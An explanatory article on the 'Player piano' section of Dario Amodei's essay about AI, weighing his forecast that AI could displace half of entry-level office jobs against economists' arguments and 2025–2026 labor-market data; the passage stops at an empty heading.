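# "Player piano": Dario Amodei's argument about AI, jobs and the concentration of wealth

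## Why Amodei expects AI to displace workers faster than they can adapt

"Player piano" is the fourth of five numbered sections in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of advanced AI that Dario Amodei published on his personal website on 26 January 2026. Amodei co-founded and runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He argues that AI could take over a large share of junior office work within a few years, and that the labor market may not recover as it did after tractors and computers. He also fears that the wealth AI creates could become so concentrated that it harms democracy.

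The whole essay turns on a thought experiment. Suppose that some 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. A national security adviser would want to know whether they had hostile aims of their own, whether terrorists could use them to cause destruction, and whether a dictator or a company could use them to seize power. Those questions fill the three sections before "Player piano". Here Amodei sets them aside and supposes that the newcomers are peaceful and simply take part in the world economy. The trouble then comes from how good they are at their work. (The section after it is a catch-all for the side effects of very fast progress.)

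Amodei describes what he calls powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee does, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its operators could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. For the labor market, the system's ability to work alone and be copied matters as much as its intelligence. A system that completes assignments on its own may not leave a job for a human operator, as a less independent tool would.

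The heading comes from the title of Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, published in 1952, though Amodei never mentions the book. The novel imagines an America where everyone's I.Q. is on public record and where people who cannot compete with machines, and have no other income, must choose between the Army and a public-works corps. A single machine-graded test in adolescence decides who may join the engineers at the top, according to the summary in *"Player Piano" (Revisited) in the Age of AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank AEI.

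### The forecast

Amodei first made his forecast in May 2025, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He repeated it at the World Economic Forum in Davos the week before the essay came out, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. In the essay, he writes that within one to five years AI "could displace" half of entry-level office jobs, even as it speeds up economic growth and science.

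Amodei's forecast is unclear about what will happen to the jobs. He first uses "displace", which means that machines will do work that people used to do. Displacement is different from unemployment, because the displaced workers may find other jobs. A little further on, he restates the forecast as half of these jobs "being disrupted", and he uses "disrupt" again in a footnote. A disrupted job could still exist, with different duties. The Axios reporters wrote "wipe out". Someone checking the forecast in 2030 could get three different answers, depending on the verb. Amodei never picks one, but he spends so much of the section on where people will go next that he must mainly have lost work in mind.

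The forecast's dates also depend on where the count starts. The window runs from May 2026 to May 2030 if counted from the interview, or from January 2027 to January 2031 if counted from the essay. Amodei did not think in January 2026 that the displacement had begun, and he complains that some critics missed the time range and thought he was describing the present. He also writes that the displacement "could" happen, and warns near the start of the essay that he does not mean to convey certainty or even likelihood.

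Amodei thinks AI may make sustained economic growth of 10–20% a year possible. At 10% an economy doubles in about seven years, and at 20% in just under four, compared with 35 years at 2%. This range is easy to confuse with the one for unemployment in the interview, where Axios reported that unemployment could "spike" to 10–20% within one to five years. The unemployment figure does not appear in "Player piano". Amodei also described to the reporters a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He expects the growth and the job losses to have the same cause, so strong growth alone would not be evidence against his prediction.

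Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive sooner than he expects it to displace workers. He sees a decent chance that it arrives within one or two years and a very strong chance that it comes within the next few. Kahn took him to be predicting it within two years, which is firmer than what he wrote. Amodei thinks such a system could do most or all jobs, not only junior ones, yet he allows up to five years for AI to displace half of entry-level jobs.

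Amodei expects diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and industries after its invention, to delay AI's effect on jobs. He talks to many companies and expects adoption to take years in some of them. His forecast already includes this delay, which he doubts will be long. He writes that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that startups will make money by helping older firms use it. Where that fails, startups with far fewer employees may push the older firms out of business.

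Amodei needs the allowance because, in an earlier prediction, he judged well what AI models would be able to do but overestimated how quickly businesses outside Anthropic would use them. Early in 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. By Kahn's account, this came largely true inside Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was still about 20–40% in January 2026.

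### How workers recovered from earlier machines

Some people who heard the 2025 warning thought Amodei was committing the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any job a machine does is lost for good. He responds by giving the standard account of how employment recovers, using farming as his example.

At first, better tools such as improved plows help with parts of the job. Each farmer produces more, and farm wages rise. Next, machines such as the seed drill and the threshing machine take over entire tasks. The farmer does less and less of the job, but each hour of farm labor produces more with the machines' help. Eventually tractors and combine harvesters do nearly everything, and farm employment collapses. Some 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms, and agriculture made up 50–60% of employment in Europe. Both figures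 are now in the low single digits. The workers moved to factories and later to offices, and after the disruption, wages rose with the economy and nearly everyone had work.

The middle stage is puzzling because machines do most of a job, yet the people in it still prosper. In Amodei's example, machines do 90% of a job, so a worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much overall. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't account for whether anyone will buy the extra output.

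If 100 junior lawyers together draft 100 contracts a day and machines take over 90% of the work on each contract, ten lawyers can handle the same load. All 100 keep their jobs only if clients want about 1,000 contracts a day. More generally, if machines do a share *a* of the work, demand has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*) to keep employment level. Demand must therefore double at 50%, rise tenfold at 90% and rise a hundredfold at 99%.

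Lower prices could cause such a rise. The 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that as steam engines became more efficient, total coal consumption went up, because coal power had become cheaper to use. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Lichtenberg (2026) applies it to human labor in the Fortune article *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. In this version, a lawyer who is ten times as productive makes legal services cheaper, which attracts more clients, and the profession ends up needing more lawyers.

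How many workers keep their jobs depends on how much more customers buy as prices fall. If the price of a contract falls to a tenth, all the lawyers stay employed as long as clients buy ten times as many, which keeps total spending the same. If the machines cost money and the price falls only to a fifth, clients have to spend twice as much to keep all the lawyers employed. That could happen with legal advice or software. It is less likely with food, because people don't eat ten times as much bread when it becomes cheap, which helps explain why farming eventually lost nearly all its workers.

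Amodei's example depends on the condition about demand, although he does not state it in the essay. (Lichtenberg reported that Amodei returned to the 90% case, more hopefully, in May 2026.) But Amodei plainly does not believe in a fixed lump of labor, since he accepts that people found other work after each earlier wave of machines. He doubts that they will find it this time, and he "would bet pretty strongly against" AI following the old pattern.

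### What Amodei thinks is different about AI

The most obvious difference between AI and earlier technologies is how fast AI is improving. In about two years, AI models went from barely completing a single line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some programmers, including engineers at Anthropic. One of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.5, outscored every previous job applicant on an engineering test that Anthropic often gives. Amodei adds in a footnote that software engineers also test and install software, manage cloud computing and do much else, but he thinks AI may soon do all of that too.

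People cannot adapt this quickly. They have to learn a new way of doing their present job, then perhaps a different job, and the models keep improving while people are learning. That improvement may speed up, because AI now helps build the next generation of AI.

Still, Amodei concedes that fast change does not in itself stop employment from recovering. It makes the transition unusually painful, because workers and employers adjust slowly. Farming families had generations to become factory workers. If they had been forced to make the same move in five years, many would have suffered badly, but the factory jobs would still have been there.

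Amodei expects AI's cognitive breadth to make it harder for workers to adapt. Earlier machines could each do a few things, and even computers, he notes, lack most human mental abilities on their own, however good they are at arithmetic. AI may come to have all of them, so it could disrupt similar occupations at the same time. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require much the same general abilities, even though the specific knowledge differs. If AI disrupted only law, young lawyers could move into consulting, and students could change their majors. If it disrupts all three at once, they will have to look for work in less similar fields, which is harder but not impossible.

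Amodei's more radical claim is that an AI with the general mental abilities of a human being would also be good at the new jobs that normally appear after machines take the old ones. Farmers could move into factory work, which was new at the time, because no machine could do it. Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute" because he thinks it replaces human work in general, including work that nobody has invented yet. If he is right, the loss of jobs will last, because displaced workers will not be able to move into new kinds of work as they usually have.

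Amodei's argument does not assume that the amount of work is fixed. Even if demand for work grew without limit, people would gain little from it if machines did every additional hour more cheaply. Accusing him of the lump of labor fallacy therefore doesn't answer this part of his case. He used the same idea in June 2026, when he suggested that lasting job loss might come from the way AI "broadly replicates human cognition", as quoted in Business Today's *We should do everything we can to prevent it* (2026).

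Amodei also observes that AI tends to climb from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top. In programming, Anthropic's models went from "a mediocre coder" to "a strong coder" to "a very strong coder", and he sees the same progression starting in white-collar work in general. Retraining helps people whose particular skill a machine has taken over, but it does much less for those whom machines outperform in every trade they could learn, because general intellectual ability is hard to change. As a disaffected engineer asks in Vonnegut's novel, "How's somebody going to up his I.Q.?" Amodei is not sure where people outperformed in this way would go, and fears that they could become an "underclass" without jobs or on very low wages.

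Some economists believe that computers and the internet favored skilled workers over unskilled ones and so widened the gap in wages, a pattern they call skill-biased technological change. Amodei acknowledges that other economists dispute this. He expects the bias from AI to be more extreme, and he describes a lasting loss for the people at the bottom.

Amodei does not explain how this part of the argument fits with his forecast about entry-level office workers. Many of those workers are graduates in law, finance or consulting. They lack experience, which comes with time, but there is no reason to think they have low ability. The underclass in his account is a different group, made up of less able people. It is also unclear how long this sorting by ability would last. Amodei writes later in the section that "in the end AI will be able to do everything", so if AI keeps improving, the less able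 would lose their work first and everybody else would follow.

The ladder argument also depends on AI improving evenly. Amodei grants in a footnote that models do not have the same strengths and weaknesses as people, but thinks they are improving at similar enough rates in all areas for this not to matter. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has since described AI's abilities as "stubbornly jagged" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*).

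The last difference concerns the remaining 10% of the job. New machines usually leave gaps that workers have to fill. A machine that makes widgets, for example, may still need a worker to load the raw material. Even if loading takes only 1% of the effort that making widgets by hand did, the workers can load enough for a hundred times as many widgets, and the factory may keep employing them all, provided again that it can sell the widgets.

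With a mechanical loom or a harvester, such a gap could stay open for decades, but AI companies deliberately look for gaps. They measure what each new model does badly, receive complaints from customers, and train the next model on tasks that the current one fails. Developers fixed early image generators' habit of drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers, which many people had taken for a permanent limit of the technology. Amodei writes that developers have dealt with pretty much every weakness of this sort, often within a few months. In the example of the contract lawyers, the machines' share of the work rises from 90% to 95% and then 99%, and the demand needed to keep everyone employed rises from ten times the original level to twenty and then a hundred, until at 100% no amount of demand is enough.

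Amodei's evidence here doesn't fully support his claim. Six-fingered hands in AI-generated images are easy to train away because anyone can spot them and there are plenty of pictures of normal hands. It may be much harder to collect examples of recognizing when a client is unhappy, or of deciding which of two bad options a company should take. His list of what software engineers do besides writing code would be a fair test of how fast AI improves at the harder skills.

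The prediction of lasting, general job loss depends on AI both affecting many fields and filling the gaps in its abilities. If AI were broad but left lasting gaps everywhere, people could make a living doing the work it couldn't do. If it closed every gap in only one field, its effect would resemble that of the combine harvester, and people would move to another field. Farm workers had both options at different times, and AI would have to remove both. Amodei worries that it will, but he allows that the labor market may be resilient enough to adapt. He commits more firmly to a narrower claim, that the short-term shock will be larger than any before it.

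## Economists and critics on whether human work will hold up

Amodei's critics also disagree with one another. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, divides the participants into three camps. The "alarmed", who include Amodei, believe AI will replace a large part of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. The "patient" expect AI to change work gradually, over several decades or longer. The "excited" think AI will create more work for people than it removes.

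The alarmed camp disagrees with the patient camp about how quickly AI will improve and how quickly firms will adopt it, and with the excited camp about how many new jobs will appear and how soon. Some technology investors share Amodei's view of adoption but still expect plenty of work for everyone.

### Slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will change the economy slowly in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its large economic effects to come "on the timescale of decades", as Tawil quotes them. Factory owners took more than forty years to redesign their factories around electric power, even though the power was available.

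Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what a model can do and how reliably it does it. They found that OpenAI's models from the end of 2025 were not much more reliable than those from a year and a half earlier, despite rapid gains in ability. If an AI gets 99% of its work right and nobody knows which 1% is wrong, someone may have to check all of it, and checking a financial model can take nearly as long as building one. In medicine, law and finance, licensing rules also restrict what a machine may do.

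Amodei answers that he has already allowed for delay, that delay will "merely buy us time", and that startups will replace firms that adapt too slowly. The point about startups answers the example of electricity well, because a new firm has no old factory to rebuild. Tawil cites an experiment in which startups chosen at random for training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. But a new law firm has to check its work and obey the licensing rules just as an old one does, and a judge can throw out either firm's brief if it cites an invented case. Amodei would probably reply that AI companies close such gaps quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor's measurements suggest that they are closing this one slowly.

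Buying time is also worth more than Amodei implies with "merely." If people stay in a profession for 40 years, about 2.5% of its members retire each year, so it could halve in 20 years without dismissals. Halving it in five years would require dismissing more than a third of its members. The slower decline would spare people who already have jobs, but it would still hurt the beginners Amodei is worried about, because it depends on not hiring them.

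### New jobs, physical work and the human touch

About 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, according to Tawil. The excited camp expects AI to create new work in a similar way. In its view, firms will need people to install AI systems and check their output, and entrepreneurs will start businesses that used to cost too much. Cheaper services will also leave customers with more money, so a family that spends less on an accountant can spend more on restaurants, a personal trainer or a new kitchen.

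One study of Finnish manufacturers supports part of this. Firms that adopted automation between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products. But a firm can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, so the result doesn't show whether employment rose overall.

Amodei's main reply is that AI will be able to do the new jobs too. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) explain how that could happen. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task people can.) They break jobs into very small tasks and argue that a new job only combines old tasks in a new way. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, has to decide what result to aim for, write a request, read the answer and judge whether to try again. People did all these things before the job existed. If machines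 can do each small task, they can do the new job as soon as someone invents it. The 60% figure shows that economies keep inventing jobs, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because in the past only people could fill most new jobs.

Some critics expect displaced office workers to move into physical jobs. Amodei doubts that these jobs will stay safe for long, since machines already do much of the work in factories and will soon do much of the driving. He also expects powerful AI to speed up the development of robots and then control them. This part of his answer is speculative. His better argument is that losing only the cognitive jobs would still be an unprecedented shock. A laid-off consultant can't become an electrician in a month, and if thousands try, electricians' pay may fall.

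He is less certain about jobs that benefit from a human touch. He points out that companies already use AI for customer service, and that many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. When his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers. None of this is strong evidence. Companies may use AI for customer service because it is cheap, even if customers dislike it, and the story about his sister is a single case involving his own product. But he reasonably asks whether there would be enough of these jobs. Even if people always want human priests, judges and nurses, these jobs would have to employ nearly everyone who lost other work. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, such "nostalgic jobs" can keep wages growing after machines can do everything, provided there are enough of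 them.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have an old argument that people would still have work to do even if AI became better than they are at every job. It rests on the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo formalized in 1817: two parties gain when each specializes in what it does relatively best, even if one of them is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith applies this principle to AI in his 2024 Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he republished two years later with clarifications.

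An invented example shows how the argument works. In an hour, an AI system can write 1,000 reports or teach 100 lessons, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson. Teaching a lesson therefore takes the AI as long as writing ten reports, but takes the person only as long as writing one. The person should teach, because each lesson they take over from the AI lets it write ten more reports while they write one fewer, which leaves nine more reports in total and the same number of lessons.

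That gives the person a job, but the pay depends on the price of AI time, because no customer will pay a human teacher more than the AI charges for an equally good lesson. If AI time costs $1 an hour, an AI lesson costs one cent, and the teacher can earn at most one cent an hour. If AI time is so scarce that it costs $10,000 an hour, an AI lesson costs $100, and the teacher can earn up to $100 an hour, even though neither the AI nor the teacher is any better or worse at their work.

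Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, the logic of comparative advantage "starts to break down". Even tiny transaction costs could make it not worth trading with people, he writes, and human wages might be very low. Comparative advantage would still determine who should do what. If the AI became a thousand times better at both jobs, it would still give up ten reports for each lesson it taught, so the person should still teach. But with AI time at $1 an hour, the teacher's maximum wage would fall to a thousandth of a cent.

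How much transaction costs matter also depends on the price of AI. If finding a human teacher takes five cents' worth of effort, a school won't bother when an AI lesson costs one cent, but the five cents is negligible when the AI lesson costs $100.

So Amodei's argument depends on AI time being cheap, but he doesn't argue in the section that it will be. He mentions a price only in a footnote about AI companies' possible revenue, where he imagines a company selling AI labor for 20% of what human labor costs. At that price, people doing the same work could earn at most a fifth of their present wages. Most families could not live on that, but it is far more than a fraction of a cent.

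Smith is more careful than his title suggests. He says that plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible, perhaps likely, if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. His main candidate is computing power, which AI needs and people don't. But AI also needs energy and land, which people need too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the land for their stables and the time spent looking after them became more valuable in other uses, and most horses disappeared. If companies could easily turn energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Smith thinks governments would step in before that happened, and he favors laws to stop data centers from taking too much energy and land.

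Many readers told Smith that computing power would become too cheap for his argument to work. He answers that abundant AI would make society richer, which would raise demand for AI and keep AI's time valuable. A writer at Econlib, an economics site, adds that chips are approaching a physical limit. Today's transistor spacing is about 140 times the width of a carbon atom, whereas the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. The comparison is misleading because chips are laid out in two dimensions, so shrinking their parts 140-fold in both directions would fit nearly 20,000 times as many into the same area. Better software can also cut costs further.

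In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages if AI could do all work and computing power kept growing without limit. He finds that each worker's wage converges to the value of the computing power needed to replace that worker. In the example, an hour of human teaching saves a hundredth of an hour of AI time, so it is worth a hundredth of the price of an hour of AI time. In Restrepo's basic model, that price settles above zero, so human work keeps some value, as Smith says. But Smith expects AI time to become more and more valuable as society gets richer, whereas in Restrepo's model its price levels off and wages stop keeping up with the economy. Labor's share of national income falls toward zero because computing power keeps growing while the amount of human work does not.

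Restrepo also explains why Amodei's "country of geniuses" would work in every essential industry, rather than leaving some entirely to people as a simple reading of Ricardo might suggest. If only people produced energy, their output would limit economic growth, so AI would have to do that work as well. Only work that growth does not depend on, perhaps including hospitality and live performance, would be left entirely to people. Even there, wages would stay below the cost of having AI do the job, so a human touch could save someone's job without raising their income over time.

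Low wages would not necessarily make people poor, because AI would also lower prices. In the example, one lesson buys ten AI-written reports whether AI time costs $1 or $10,000, up from one report before AI. Restrepo proves more generally that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If they did, workers could do better by withdrawing into a zone without AI and producing things for one another.

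Restrepo compares the future with an economy in which computers do no work at all, so people could still earn much less than they do today. Some groups could lose even if total wages rose. The proof also fails if people have to compete with AI for land or energy, which is the problem Smith's horses had.

Another paper, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), offers more hope for physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking across a room, often take far more computing power than things they find hard, such as mathematics. If automating essential physical tasks takes enough computing power, people could keep doing them for a long time, and labor would keep a share of income. That share would again depend on how scarce computing power was.

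### Motive and competence

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who used to lead AI research at Meta, wrote in April 2026 that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labor market (Business Today, 2026). LeCun told people not to listen to LeCun himself on the subject either. In another post, LeCun (2026) recommended "reputable economists", including Philippe Aghion, Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson and David Autor.

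Yann LeCun soon went against his own advice. In May, he told Axios that there was "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). Amodei disputes this, and calling AI "just another set of tools" doesn't answer his argument that AI could also do the new jobs.

LeCun also warned that chief executives have a "vested interest" in making their products sound powerful (Fortune China, 2026). Other critics accuse Amodei of "doom marketing", meaning that he advertises his AI by frightening people about what it can do. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been among his harshest critics. In June 2025 Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says (Fortune, 2025). A month later he argued in Axios that people who become more productive and have more ideas will do more,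 so some jobs will go but "there will be more jobs" overall. By 2026 he was calling the forecast ridiculous and accusing executives who make such claims of having a God complex and confusing jobs with tasks (The News International, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics*, 2026).

Amodei replied in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026. He said that he talks about possible solutions in every interview, that he devotes pages of his essay to the difference between tasks and jobs, and that clips a few seconds long give people the wrong impression. He said he was about as worried as before. The essay does discuss at length jobs that machines can do only in part, which answers Huang's complaint about tasks. Amodei's reply doesn't disprove the charge of marketing, because someone can propose solutions and still benefit from the publicity.

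But the charge doesn't show whether the forecast is true, and Huang has a vested interest too. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and would lose business if public fear slowed them down. Amodei's warnings may make Claude sound impressive, but they also encourage governments to tax and regulate companies like his.

### Economists nearer to Amodei

The economists LeCun recommends do not all share his confidence, and some of their colleagues hold views close to Amodei's. Tawil quotes Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia as suggesting that labor could become "optional for the economy" if AGI succeeds. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic in July 2026, and Restrepo discloses that he has sat on the company's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. Some readers may see these ties as vested interests, but they can check the two economists' mathematics for themselves.

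In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising. At first, automation raises wages, because workers concentrate on the remaining tasks and machines make their work more valuable. Later, too many workers compete for too few tasks, and wages fall even before machines can do everything. In the basic model, an economy with nine units of capital for each unit of labor reaches this turning point when machines can do 90% of tasks. Investing in more machines delays the fall, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

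The two economists simulate several futures:

- If the hardest human tasks stay out of reach and there are enough of them, wages rise indefinitely.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, the economy grows about ten times as fast as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- If AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones, wages collapse and then recover once investment catches up.

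The last of these fits Amodei's more cautious claim that the short-term shock will be unprecedented even if the labor market eventually adapts. None of the simulations is evidence that automation will be fast, because Korinek and Suh took the 5-to-20-year range from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun includes Hinton among the people he says not to consult about jobs.

In July 2026 Korinek, Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham organized an open letter called "We Must Act Now". More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days it had almost 2,000 signatures. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported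 that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

The letter has four sentences. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They name "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They are firm only about the need to act now, by studying the economics of AI and building institutions to steer it toward complementing people. They don't predict how many jobs will go or when, and they don't endorse any policy.

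People with very different expectations could therefore sign the letter. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's effect on jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The letter's vagueness also drew criticism. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to urging policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". Mordecai Kurz of Stanford signed, but thought the letter too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow.

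Acemoglu, an MIT economist and one of the Nobel laureates who signed, had long argued that neither theory nor data supported the most enthusiastic forecasts of AI's economic benefits. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that Acemoglu was surprised by how AI's abilities accelerated around the start of 2026. Acemoglu still called Amodei's forecast "unrealistic", but said that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years and that the disruption would be huge. Guggenheim describes this as 10% displacement, although Acemoglu spoke only of what AI could do. Acemoglu shortened Amodei's window of one to five years to "a couple of years", which makes the forecast easier to reject.

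The two predictions may be closer than they sound, because Acemoglu is talking about all jobs and Amodei about entry-level office jobs. If one job in ten were an entry-level office job, and AI displaced half of those in five years, 5% of all jobs would be lost, which is the same pace as 10% in ten years. But the losses Amodei predicts would fall much more heavily on young graduates, and he expects the displacement to continue beyond that.

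## What the labor market shows so far

It is too early to tell whether Amodei's forecast is right. Even counting from his May 2025 interview, the period it covers began only in May 2026 and runs to May 2030. He also never named a statistic that would show whether he was right, and the obvious candidates can rise or fall independently of one another.

If a firm with 100 junior accountants replaces 50 of them with AI, unemployment rises until they find other work. If it instead stops replacing people who leave, it could have 50 fewer accountants within a few years without dismissing anyone. The unemployment rate may hardly move in that case, because the graduates it would have hired may be waiting tables or back at university. If the firm keeps all 100 but has them check an AI's bookkeeping, only their tasks have changed. AI has displaced workers in both of the first two cases, so a low unemployment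 rate doesn't by itself show that Amodei is wrong.

A fairer test would compare how many people hold entry-level office jobs with how many would hold them without AI. Nobody can observe the second number, so researchers estimate it by comparing occupations with high and low AI exposure, a measure of how much of the work AI can do or already does. For scale, a workforce that halves in five years shrinks by about 13% a year.

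### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP data to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how well language models could do the work, and measures changes since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

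Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there are now 89, compared with the 110 there would be if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. Nearly half of this 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Among workers of all ages, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so the three economists see no widespread displacement.

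The 19% measures something different from the 16% in the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, though people often compare them. The 16% came from a statistical model that adjusts for whatever else was happening at each firm. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' summary of the update, acknowledges that such estimates have become more sensitive to how the model is set up. On the simpler measure used for the 19%, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in 11 months.

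At that pace, the gap would reach about 35% by May 2030. That is less than half, but it would still make this a very bad decade to graduate in. The gap took 32 months to reach 15% and has grown slightly more slowly since, whereas Amodei's argument implies that its growth should accelerate as the models improve.

The details fit Amodei's forecast about beginners fairly well. Employers are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but they are not dismissing more of them. The declines are largest where people use Claude to do a task for them. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds is about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in this automated use, but there is no such pattern where people mostly use Claude as a collaborator. The gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, which somewhat supports his claim that AI affects many fields at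 once.

The labor market evidence gives less support to Amodei's idea that AI climbs a ladder of ability. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while older workers have gained in occupations that rely on practice. This suggests that young workers lack experience rather than ability, and they can eventually gain that experience if somebody hires them.

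There is good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. This is hard to interpret, because something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates, but AI may also be best at the things universities teach.

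The timing also complicates the case that AI caused the decline. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI boomed relative to other jobs early in the pandemic, then began to slip back in mid-2020, long before ChatGPT was released. About 13 points of the 30-point relative fall since then only reversed the boom. The other 17 points came later and are harder to explain without AI.

The most serious problem is that the pattern is much weaker in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups grew by about 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 in the American Community Survey, and the 2-point increase could be chance. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The survey comparison stops in 2024, so it can't show whether the national gap has since grown to match the one in the ADP data.

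### Evidence from other countries

France has a similar split between young people in exposed jobs and everyone else. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, uses administrative records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs. According to Le Monde Informatique's article *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21–29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed from November 2022 to March 2026. The article puts the difference at about 75,000 fewer hires a year in exposed occupations.

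But young people also left permanent jobs less often, with departures falling by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. A firm that loses fewer workers needs fewer replacements, so the drop in departures could explain much of the fall in hiring. Less hiring could also have led to fewer departures, since people hold on to their jobs when they see few openings. Either way, Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

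In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for weak youth hiring, as MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). An Irish government report, covered by Gizmodo, found that employers had adjusted to AI mainly by hiring fewer people, which is closer to the Stanford conclusion.

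### Unemployment

In a March 2026 study, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory looked for job losses in the unemployment figures. They measured "observed exposure", which counts the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and that people already use Claude for at work. Automated use gets full weight, and use as an aid gets half. Computer programmers had the highest exposure, with 75% of their work covered. Cooks, lifeguards and bartenders were among the 30% of workers with no exposure.

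They then used the monthly US household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT came out. They estimated that they could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", which would double unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, should be easy to see.

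The test is much less useful for beginners. Someone who has never had a job has no previous occupation in the survey, so the economists can't place them in either group. People who give up looking don't count as unemployed. When Massenkoff and McCrory looked at hiring instead, they found that workers aged 22–25 were 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022. The result was only just statistically significant, but it agrees with the Stanford data.

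In a July 2026 essay on X, McCrory used newer data and still found that unemployment had not risen among exposed workers relative to others. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote, at least not because of AI, as Lichtenberg reported. The national unemployment rate was 4.2% in June and 4.0% in November, though employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

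Economic growth hasn't surged either. US labor productivity grew by 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, up from 1.6% before the pandemic, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of McCrory's essay. Amodei thinks powerful AI could make the whole economy grow much faster, by 10–20% a year.

### Other reasons for weak hiring

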